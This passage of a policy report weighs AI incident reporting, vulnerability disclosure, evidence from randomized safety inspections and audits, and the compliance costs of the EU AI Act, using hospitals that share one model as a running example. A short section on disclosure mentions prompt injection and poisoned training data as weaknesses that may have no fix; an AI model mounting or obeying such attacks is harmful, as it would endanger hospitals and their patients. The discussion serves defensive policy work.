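A regulator or a patient's lawyer may use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Companies with cautious lawyers may therefore investigate for longer before reporting, write less or decide that an event doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident. California tries to reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from its public records law and publishing only anonymous summaries, but a hospital then can't look up whether the model it uses was involved in an incident.

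Australia is considering both legal protections and criminal penalties for AI companies. After the Medicare breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". In another, the review suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit what the government may do with information about cyberattacks. The review also suggests exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

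These aims can conflict, since a company that fears prosecution has a stronger reason to keep quiet. One solution is to bar prosecutors from using a company's report against it, but let them bring a case with evidence from elsewhere. A company that hid an incident would also face a heavier penalty than one that reported it promptly. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

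### Warning users without helping attackers

Publishing a report about a security flaw might help someone attack a hospital, which isn't a risk with a report about missing doses. Software companies and researchers usually deal with this through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public after the maker fixes it. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, allows earlier publication if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maker doesn't respond.

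Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), argue for extending these practices to machine learning but explain why the fit is imperfect. An ordinary bug is usually a mistake in identifiable lines of code, which a programmer can correct. A machine-learning system can have such bugs too, but attackers can also poison its training data or design inputs that deceive it. Those weaknesses come from how the system learned, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Retraining is expensive, may not remove the weakness and can introduce others.

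Prompt injection has no complete repair, so keeping the details secret until a flaw is repaired, which makes sense when a repair takes 90 days, could mean never telling the hospitals. But publishing the exact wording of an attack could expose every product on the model, and perhaps other providers' models with the same weakness. Deciding what to report is also difficult, because some input will fool almost any model.

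A provider could tell its customers which function is at risk and what to do about it, while sharing the attack itself only with other providers and a security agency. A hospital can stop its message sorter from opening links without seeing the attacker's text, but it needs the warning in time to turn that function off, sent to an address that someone reads at night.

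## Have standards and inspections reduced failures in other industries?

Most rules for AI are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent failures. Governments have inspected factories and clinics for much longer, and have sometimes chosen which ones to visit by lottery. Results from those lotteries are easier to trust, partly because inspectors otherwise often visit a workplace after a bad accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

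### Safety inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose which firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied.

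The study used insurance claims to count injuries, rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. A firm's recorded injuries can therefore rise even as the workplace gets safer.

There was no clear evidence that the inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jobs, wages and sales showed no clear change either. But the 95% confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss.

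The design was also weaker than the word "randomized" suggests. The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not which others had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors had some freedom to skip firms on the list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

In a later study, the same three researchers followed 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate. OSHA, the federal safety agency, had used a lottery to choose which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7% of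 the time. The study found no significant effect on the businesses, good or bad.

The 3% figure probably understates how much an inspection reduces injuries. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces selected for inspection, and they later visited 24% of the others. Dividing 3% by this 56-point difference in inspection rates gives a reduction of about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection. The 9% deserves a little less trust because it comes from a different analysis than the one the researchers had committed to in advance. A fair estimate seems to be between 3% and 9%.

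That is far less than the 50% reduction in the earlier example of 100 hospitals that share a model. If a standard cut the model's failure rate by 9%, the chance that all 100 hospitals fail in a given year would drop from 2% to 1.82%. Factory injuries are a poor guide to AI, and these studies measured only the effect of an extra inspection on workplaces that already had to follow the rules, not the effect of the rules themselves or of the threat of a visit. Still, anyone who expects an AI standard to halve failures needs a reason to think it would work so much better than a safety inspection.

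Inspections might prevent more injuries if regulators chose their targets better. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to pick the workplaces most likely to improve. They note in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. An AI regulator would have less need to choose, because it could examine every leading provider.

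### When someone else pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must send the regulator an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this system for a random half, approximately, of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, bonuses went to the auditors whose readings came closest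 to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The reform cut this share by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement came from the incentives and didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, which risked the most if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close plants or had their power cut off in over 70% of cases when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in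 under 10% of cases when they were less than 50% over. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, so a regulator that tracked only compliance would have missed most of the benefit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the reform mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually collude with the engineers who check them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

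More inspections without better information achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment that doubled the rate of plant inspections, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest, and the paper estimates that the visits the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as random ones. This suggests that auditing an AI system right after a major update would achieve more than adding an audit on an arbitrary date.

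### Higher scores, but better care?

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) describes the experiment closest to the hospital example, which took place in Kenya. The researchers worked with the health ministry on new minimum standards for patient safety. They divided all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets the standards would apply to. Inspectors scored each facility on a checklist, then gave it a deadline for improvements or recommended closing it. Facilities received no money or training.

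A few months after the inspections ended, the researchers themselves scored the facilities. Those under the new standards scored 0.49 standard deviations higher, and even public facilities, which had no extra budget, improved by 0.31. Prices did not go up for the average patient, and people used the facilities as much as before. In some markets, inspectors also gave facilities a letter grade to display to patients, but this made no further difference. Closures worked less well, because new facilities often replaced the closed ones, or the owners reopened without a licence.

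Bedoya and colleagues had no usable data on deaths or infections, so they had to assume that a better checklist score means safer patients. That assumption failed in Tanzania, where King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, tested SafeCare, a programme that certifies clinics step by step and offers them mentoring, training and access to loans. *A Narrative Review of Recent Antibiotic Prescribing Practices in Ambulatory Care* reports that clinics in the programme scored 4.4 percentage points higher on SafeCare's own standards. But when actors posed as patients, staff at these clinics treated 27.0% of them correctly, compared with 29.2% at the other clinics.

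Only one randomised trial has tested hospital accreditation, in which an outside body approves a whole hospital. The trial covered 20 public hospitals in South Africa (*A systematic review of hospital accreditation*). Compliance with the standards rose from 38% to 76% in the accredited group and from 37% to 38% in the other group (*The standard of healthcare accreditation standards*). This shows that hospitals can learn to meet a standard, but whether patients benefit is much less clear. *Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023), which covers 33 earlier reviews, concludes that the evidence "remains contested".

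A model provider could also raise its score on a certification test without reducing the number of doses its model gets wrong in hospitals. Evaluations of an AI standard should therefore measure hospital errors as well as test scores.

### Do certificates make firms safer, or do safer firms get certificates?

Most certificates are voluntary, and careful firms are more likely to want one. These firms would probably have had fewer accidents even without one. Researchers call this *selection*, and it can make a useless certificate look effective.

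Levine gives an example based on a US programme that recognises workplaces with unusually few injuries. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some firms have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join. Comparing members' injury rates before and after they adopted the methods would make the programme look effective when it wasn't. To avoid this error, researchers would also have to follow the firms that adopted the methods but failed to qualify.

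OHSAS 18001 is a safety-management standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, prescribes procedures but sets no limit on failures. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) investigated whether certified workplaces are safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with official US injury data. BSI, which sells this kind of certification, reports that the researchers studied about 300 certified sites and found 20% fewer injuries and illnesses, and it calls this conclusive proof that certification makes workplaces safer.

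Certification may not explain the whole 20%, because nobody assigned the certificates at random. Researchers can compare a certified site with an uncertified one that had a similar injury record, and check whether their injury rates diverge after certification. This removes differences that already existed, but not the effects of other changes made at the same time. For example, a factory might hire a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the most dangerous machine. The 20% is encouraging for management standards, but it would be risky to expect the same from a provider that gets certified only because a customer demands it.

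The reported effect of the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is more striking, but the evidence is weaker. To get the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself on five kinds of protection against common cyberattacks, and an outside body verifies its answers. For the Plus version, testers also examine the organisation's systems. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and presents this as proof that the scheme works.

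But certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, that only careful firms get certified, and that a fifth of uncertified firms are also careful. Each year, 8.2% of uncertified firms would then make a claim (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%), compared with 1% of certified firms. The rate for certified firms would be 88% lower even if certification had no effect.

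Certification probably prevents some attacks, since the five protections block very common, well-understood ones. The government could measure the effect by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply for help, then comparing the two groups' claims a few years later. Until then, nobody should expect a basic AI security certificate to prevent 92% of attacks.

### Why boiler standards worked

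On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state introduced rules for building boilers a few years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. Over the following decades, boiler explosions became much rarer, even though engineers used higher steam pressures.

Engineers knew why boilers burst. Steam pulls the wall of a round boiler apart with a stress of roughly *pr*/*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the wall's thickness. In a boiler with a radius of 750 mm, a wall 10 mm thick and a pressure of 1 newton per square millimetre (about ten times atmospheric pressure), the stress is 1 × 750 / 10 = 75 newtons per square millimetre. If the steel tears at 375, the wall is five times as strong as it needs to be.

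A boiler code can turn this into a rule about wall thickness. The code also has to allow for weak seams and rust, which inspectors can look for. They can also test the boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure above its working level. If the wall fails, the boiler leaks or cracks without the violent explosion that steam would cause.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how many explosions the boiler codes prevented. Steel also got better, welding replaced rivets, and many factories switched from boilers to electric motors. Insurance companies had been inspecting boilers since the nineteenth century. But it is unusually clear how the rules would prevent explosions, because a thicker wall holds more pressure.

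### What the certification of the 737 MAX missed

Aviation has some of the strictest certification of any industry, and the US regulator, the FAA, certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had failed, and software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

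The sensor was a single point of failure in the strict sense, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers it as a separate topic. The certification process missed the danger for several reasons.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. According to AirInsight, that label would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA.

The process relied on pilots as the fallback. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assume a pilot will react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Most airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed.

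The FAA never saw that test result. Boeing had recorded it in six internal reports, but CBS News notes that the rules did not require the company to disclose it. One employee had also questioned the use of a single sensor.

The FAA leaves part of its certification work to the manufacturer's own staff. Critics told Good Morning America that this creates a conflict of interest. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, replied that the system was not broken but accepted that it could improve.

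*Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the FAA told Boeing to make MCAS use two sensors before the plane could fly again. Engineers had known for decades that a critical system should not depend on one part.

The hospitals' dictation product could go wrong in the same way. It may well fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category and so get less scrutiny than the message sorter. Its fallback is a doctor who is supposed to read every note before signing it. An assessor should test how often a doctor at the end of a night shift notices a wrong dose, and should ask the provider for every internal test that went badly.

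### Would the same conditions hold for AI models?

Standards seem to work best when people know what causes a failure and can measure whether a firm meets the requirement, inspectors are independent of the firm, and failing an inspection has consequences. General-purpose models meet some of these conditions better than others.

The causes of outages are mostly familiar, and engineers know how to guard against updates like the one behind OpenAI's fifteen-hour outage. No formula like *pr*/*t* exists for wrong answers, and even the provider may not know why a model garbles one drug name and not another. But the Kenyan inspectors could insist on clean needles without a complete theory of infection. Similarly, a standard could require tests on known sources of error, such as new drugs and noisy wards, though it would still miss faults that nobody has thought of.

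Outages are easy to measure, but wrong answers are hard to measure because an assessor can certify a failure rate only for a narrow use. Audits of AI models would be easier to check than audits of factories, however. In Gujarat, engineers typically repeated a measurement ten days after the auditor's visit, when the plant's emissions might have changed. A second team could repeat an AI test on the same version of the model within hours. Surprise checks on auditors would therefore be fairly cheap, and a regulator could introduce them without waiting for better ways to test models.

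The new AI laws' provisions for auditor independence look more like Gujarat's system before the reform than after it. Under the Illinois law, for example, developers will hire their own auditors. The law has rules on conflicts of interest, but Gujarat also had formal safeguards before the reform. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Nearly a third of audits were still wrong about compliance. A regulator could collect fees from AI developers and assign the auditors itself, but it would have few to choose from, whereas 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the Gujarat experiment.

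The comparison is weakest for penalties. When Gujarat's regulator cuts off power to a polluting factory, only that factory stops. If a regulator shut down a model that 100 hospitals use, it would cause the simultaneous failure that the standard was meant to prevent. After the second 737 MAX crash, aviation authorities grounded the whole fleet, but airlines that owned other aircraft could use those. Hospitals without a fallback could not switch, and a provider that knows this may not take the threat of a shutdown seriously. Fines, or a ban on new customers until the provider fixes the fault, would be more credible threats.

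The experiments also measured failures that mostly happen separately. An injury in one Californian factory doesn't make an injury in another more likely. The results can therefore give a rough idea of how far an AI standard might lower a model's failure rate, but not of how many hospitals would still fail on the same day.

A regulator could run a similar experiment with AI. There are too few model providers to compare, but there are many firms like the maker of the dictation product, and a lottery could decide which of them get an extra audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 9%, researchers would need to record about 1,800 garbled doses in each group. If products garble one dose in 10,000 notes, that means 18 million notes per group. Twelve hospitals that each dictate 500 notes a day would need more than eight years to produce that many, while 600 hospitals would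 need about two months. It would take longer if many of the products ran on the same model, because their errors would not be independent.

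## What do these measures cost, and who pays?

A safety inspection seems to prevent between 3% and 9% of serious injuries in American workplaces. An AI standard that did no better could still be worth having if it was cheap. Most published cost estimates are for European rules, and many come from organisations that wanted those rules to be stricter or weaker. The estimates also cover very different companies. The provider of the hospitals' model may earn billions, while the firm that sells the message sorter may have 50 employees.

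### What the model's provider would pay

The Future Society, a non-profit that argues for stricter AI rules, estimated the costs for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced the toughest draft of the Act then under negotiation, which differs from the final law. It assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would test each model for at least three months, and that each model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second. The columns below show three model sizes, measured by the number of calculations used in training.

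| Cost per model | 10²⁴ calculations | GPT-4 | 10²⁶ calculations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests by the provider's own staff | €0.36 million | €0.51 million | €0.64 million |
| Outside evaluation | €0.10 million | €0.16 million | €0.41 million |
| Documents and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total | €0.82 million | €1.03 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

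The Future Society calls these costs negligible. Its percentages are low partly because it counts the full price of the chips, which a provider can reuse for later models. If it counted only a quarter of the hardware price for GPT-4, the share would rise from 0.22% to about 0.7%, which is still small.

The price of the outside evaluation now looks too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in API credits, excluding salaries. Testing AI agents is expensive because one attempt can take many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or roughly $1.84 a run. At that price, the 30,000 error-free runs needed to support a claim of "under one failure in 10,000" would cost about $55,000 for one mix of tasks, and a general-purpose model handles many such mixes.

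The Future Society's estimate leaves out the cost of protecting providers' most capable models from theft, which the EU's Code of Practice also requires. But even if the total cost for GPT-4 were ten times the estimate, it would be only about 2% of the investment.

### What the seller of the message sorter would pay

The most detailed figures come from a study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many hours each new duty would take and what those hours would cost. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led the study. The Commission wanted the law, though the researchers checked their figures with companies and certification bodies.

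They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system would then cost €29,277, or about 17% of that:

- €10,733 for robustness and accuracy;
- €7,764 for human oversight;
- €4,390 for documents and records;
- €3,627 for information to users;
- €2,763 for training data.

Renda and colleagues reduced the estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to roughly €18,700, to account for learning over time and for the part of this work that companies would do without a law.

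An outside examination of the finished product would add €16,800 to €23,000. Setting up a quality management system (written procedures for building and checking products) and having an outside body assess it would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Most of the yearly amount is for staff to oversee the system, and €9,000 is for the audit. A firm that sells several AI products can spread much of the system's cost among them.

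The estimate for testing is the weakest. Renda and colleagues found that prices for testing in comparable industries ranged from €100 to €1 million, with an average of €10,000. Experts told them that testing AI would probably cost more because there were no common test procedures.

Real prices have started to appear since then. BSI (2025), which sells conformity assessments, lists a rate of €545 an hour for additional work, or about €22,000 for a week of an assessor's time.

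### Does the AI Act cost €31 billion?

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, reduce AI investment by almost 20%, and cost a small firm with one high-risk system up to €400,000 (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Mueller based his figures on a study by Renda and colleagues, and the institution that led the study objected.

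CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that Mueller multiplied the 17% by all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total. If the share is 10%, Mueller's €31 billion falls to €3.1 billion. It falls further if companies already do some of the required work. Renda and colleagues' own projections for those five years add up to about €2.4 billion for compliance and €2 billion for conformity assessments. Together that is €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's total.

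Mueller's argument about quality management is stronger. The €4.4 billion figure is based on the assumption that every high-risk system goes through the cheaper product examination, although the Act also requires the seller to have a quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defend leaving out the cost of that system on the grounds that most companies that make AI systems already have one. Tech Monitor quotes a reply that describes €400,000 as a "truly exceptional case" because it applies the maximum price to a firm with no existing system.

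However, this omission can't justify the €31 billion figure. A firm that pays the maximum to set up a quality management system and then maintains it for five years spends about €687,000. Nearly 39,000 firms would have to do that to close the gap, and each would have to sell a high-risk AI system. But a single small firm without a quality management system could realistically face a bill of several hundred thousand euros.

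The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) sensibly advised readers to check who sits on the boards of think tanks like Mueller's, but the arithmetic is a better reason to reject his total. CEPS was also defending its own work, and it conceded that the true costs could be higher or lower than its estimate. There is very little independent evidence in this dispute. Even a separate critique, *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, relies mainly on the same study and the Commission's impact assessment.

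The €31 billion figure remained in use after the dispute. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has it in the headline and cites documents from 2025. It also cites the German AI Association, which represents AI companies and puts costs at €300,000 a year for operations, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that the changes would save companies and authorities €297 million to €433 million. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler documents for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates as simplistic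 and one-sided. If a seller saves €5,000 by writing a shorter manual, but twelve hospitals each spend €1,000 finding the missing information, the total cost rises and shifts to the hospitals.

### Waiting, and paying again after every update

Renda and colleagues acknowledge that a company loses income while it waits for a certificate, but they don't estimate how much. If the message sorter would earn €50,000 a month and its seller has to wait six months for an assessor, the delay costs €300,000, about as much as a new quality management system. A long wait is quite possible, because they found qualified assessment bodies to be in extremely short supply.

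For a large provider, delay could easily be the biggest cost. If a provider earns $70 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay costs it about $67 million in sales, far more than The Future Society's estimate for all the tests and documents. Not all of this is a loss to society, since some customers keep using the old model and others buy from a competitor. The delay is well worth it if the extra week reveals that the new model drops doses.

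Repeated checks cost little each time, but many firms have to pay for them. BSI charges at least €1,088 to reissue a certificate, for example when the certificate's scope changes. That covers two hours of work and no new tests. Firms also pay for their own checks. If the provider updates its model four times a year and a firm checks 3,000 notes after each update, at two minutes a note and €40 an hour, each check costs €4,000, or €16,000 a year. If 500 firms build on the same model, together they spend €8 million a year, much of it looking for the same faults.

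If the provider ran common tests for each update and published the results, the firms could reduce their own checks. Even at €250,000 an update, those tests would cost only €1 million a year. The provider has little reason to run them for free, because the savings would go to its customers.

### What would public auditors cost?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio cited on costs, estimates how many people a government would need for audits, but not what companies would pay. It compares nine audit systems, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification and nuclear plant cybersecurity.

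Public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when a failure could hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Aviation authorities, for instance, help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the authority supervises them. Stein and colleagues want public staff to be directly involved in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle most audits of management and security.

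One paper concludes that AI regulators in a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. It calls its estimates rough and doesn't measure whether better-staffed regulators prevent more failures. By comparison, the European Commission estimated in November 2025 that its proposed new tasks under the AI Act would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

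An AI regulator with 300 employees would need €45 million a year if each employee cost €150,000, including offices and equipment. Stein and colleagues recommend combining taxpayers' money with industry fees. The European Medicines Agency is funded this way. Renda and colleagues report that it had 869 employees and a budget of €358 million in 2020, and that about 86% of its budget comes from fees and charges. Such fees could also pay for auditors whom the regulator assigns, as in the Gujarat experiment.

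### Why complexity is a separate objection

Even if a company knows the price of every test, it may not know which rules apply to it. Lawyers and consultants can help, but Renda and colleagues left their fees out of the main estimate of the Act's cost because they vary so much between companies. The estimate therefore omits much of the cost of the complexity that critics complain about.

One cause is overlapping rules. If the message sorter is a medical device, its seller must follow both medical device law and the AI Act, plus data protection law if it handles patients' records. COCIR, which represents makers of medical technology, complains of a "double or even triple layer" of rules in its *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus*. In a more neutral study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues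 (2025) find that each law is well targeted but that together they are significantly complex.

A faulty update that also exposes patients' data might require separate reports under cybersecurity and data protection law, each with its own form and deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) finds overwhelming support among companies, authorities and consumer organisations for simpler rules on reporting cyber incidents. The Commission has proposed a single channel for such reports, which would save companies work.

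Missing standards are another cause. The Commission warned that delays in standards and guidance could significantly increase the cost of compliance, and this concern contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. A firm that has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means may pay for unnecessary tests or skip necessary ones. In a consultation on the EU's AI strategy that drew 230 responses, 52 AI developers named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a major obstacle. Companies with complaints are more likely to answer consultations, so the number can't show how common the problem is. Many small firms asked for guidance and subsidised assessments rather than changes to the law. Most of the campaign groups that responded opposed any delay to the rules, warning that it would send the wrong signal to companies about to invest in compliance.

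The third difficulty is that the provider and the seller have different duties but need the same information. The seller of the message sorter must show that its product is robust, but only the provider knows how it trained the model. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that sellers of high-risk systems struggle to get the information they need, particularly when they build on open-source models. A volunteer project may have nobody to answer a compliance questionnaire. If this difficulty pushes sellers towards large commercial providers, more hospitals will depend on the same few models.

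Duplicated compliance work is a smaller problem in the United States than one might expect from the number of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Developers may therefore be able to meet most of the three states' requirements with one framework and one set of documents, though only Illinois requires an annual outside audit.

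### Do fixed costs protect the largest providers?

Suppose an audit programme costs $10 million a year regardless of a provider's size. A provider with $100 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on the programme, which might wipe out its profit. A provider with $70 billion in revenue would spend only about 0.014%.

The same happens among the firms that build on the models. Renda and colleagues assumed that about half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality management system is the same for every firm, and the rest grows with the number of employees. The study gives totals for firms with 50 and 100 employees, and the total for 10 is calculated from its formula. The last column shows the cost per employee.

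| Employees | First-year cost for one product, with no existing system | Cost per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

Some companies told the researchers they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Renda and colleagues still expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms, and thought costs would fall as assessors gained experience and competed.

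Experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) suggests that such effects can be large. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the technology suppliers they used, such as companies that place adverts or count visitors. Within a week of GDPR taking effect in May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most.

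In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Both studies are about privacy rules, which restrict how companies make money from data. Reliability standards don't restrict this, so their effect on competition may well be smaller.

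However, the effect could matter a great deal for joint failures. In the earlier example, two models that share half their faults left the hospitals without service in 1.01% of years. If a standard halves each model's failure rate but its cost drives the second provider out of business, the hospitals depend on one model that fails in 1% of years, which is almost no improvement. Losing small dictation firms would matter less for this risk, since many of them run on the same model.

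Supporters of standards reply, first, that laws can exempt small companies. The audit requirement in Illinois applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are not due until 2028, so there are no prices yet, but even a $10 million audit would be at most 2% of such a company's revenue. However, the websites in Johnson and colleagues' study chose their suppliers themselves. A hospital's lawyers might similarly prefer a provider with a certificate, even if the law exempts the smaller one.

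Companies can also share certificates, so that 500 firms using the same model don't each have to prove the same facts about it if the provider's certificate covers them. Renda and colleagues found that small firms liked the idea of sharing test systems and legal advice. However, firms that use the same tests can miss the same flaws.

The most persuasive reply is that compliance is cheap compared with building a leading model. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect training costs to push the market towards very few providers even without regulation. A newcomer that can raise €457 million for a model like GPT-4 is unlikely to give up over another €1 million for compliance. The argument is weaker for smaller models, which a hospital might use as a cheap fallback. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among these models, and compliance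 takes a larger share of their budgets.

Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading providers somewhat like public utilities, with requirements for quality and reliability, because customers with few alternatives can't easily punish bad service. They also warn that large companies may lobby for rules that keep competitors out. The Brookings Institution, which published their paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon but states that donors don't influence its findings.

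### When does a standard pay for itself?

Suppose a standard costs $20 million a year in total, and a joint failure of the model would cause $5 billion of damage. The standard breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that failure by 0.4 percentage points (20 million / 5 billion = 0.004).

Whether that is realistic depends on how likely the failure was to begin with. If the chance was 2% a year, the standard has to cut it by a fifth, to 1.6%, to break even. The workplace inspections seem to have achieved a cut of 9% at most, which here would be 0.18 percentage points, worth $9 million a year. If the chance was 5%, the same 9% cut would be worth $22.5 million a year, more than the standard costs.

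This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $50 million. Most people would rather pay the certain amount. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, account for this by subtracting a penalty from an investment's expected value:

risk-adjusted value = *E* − λσ

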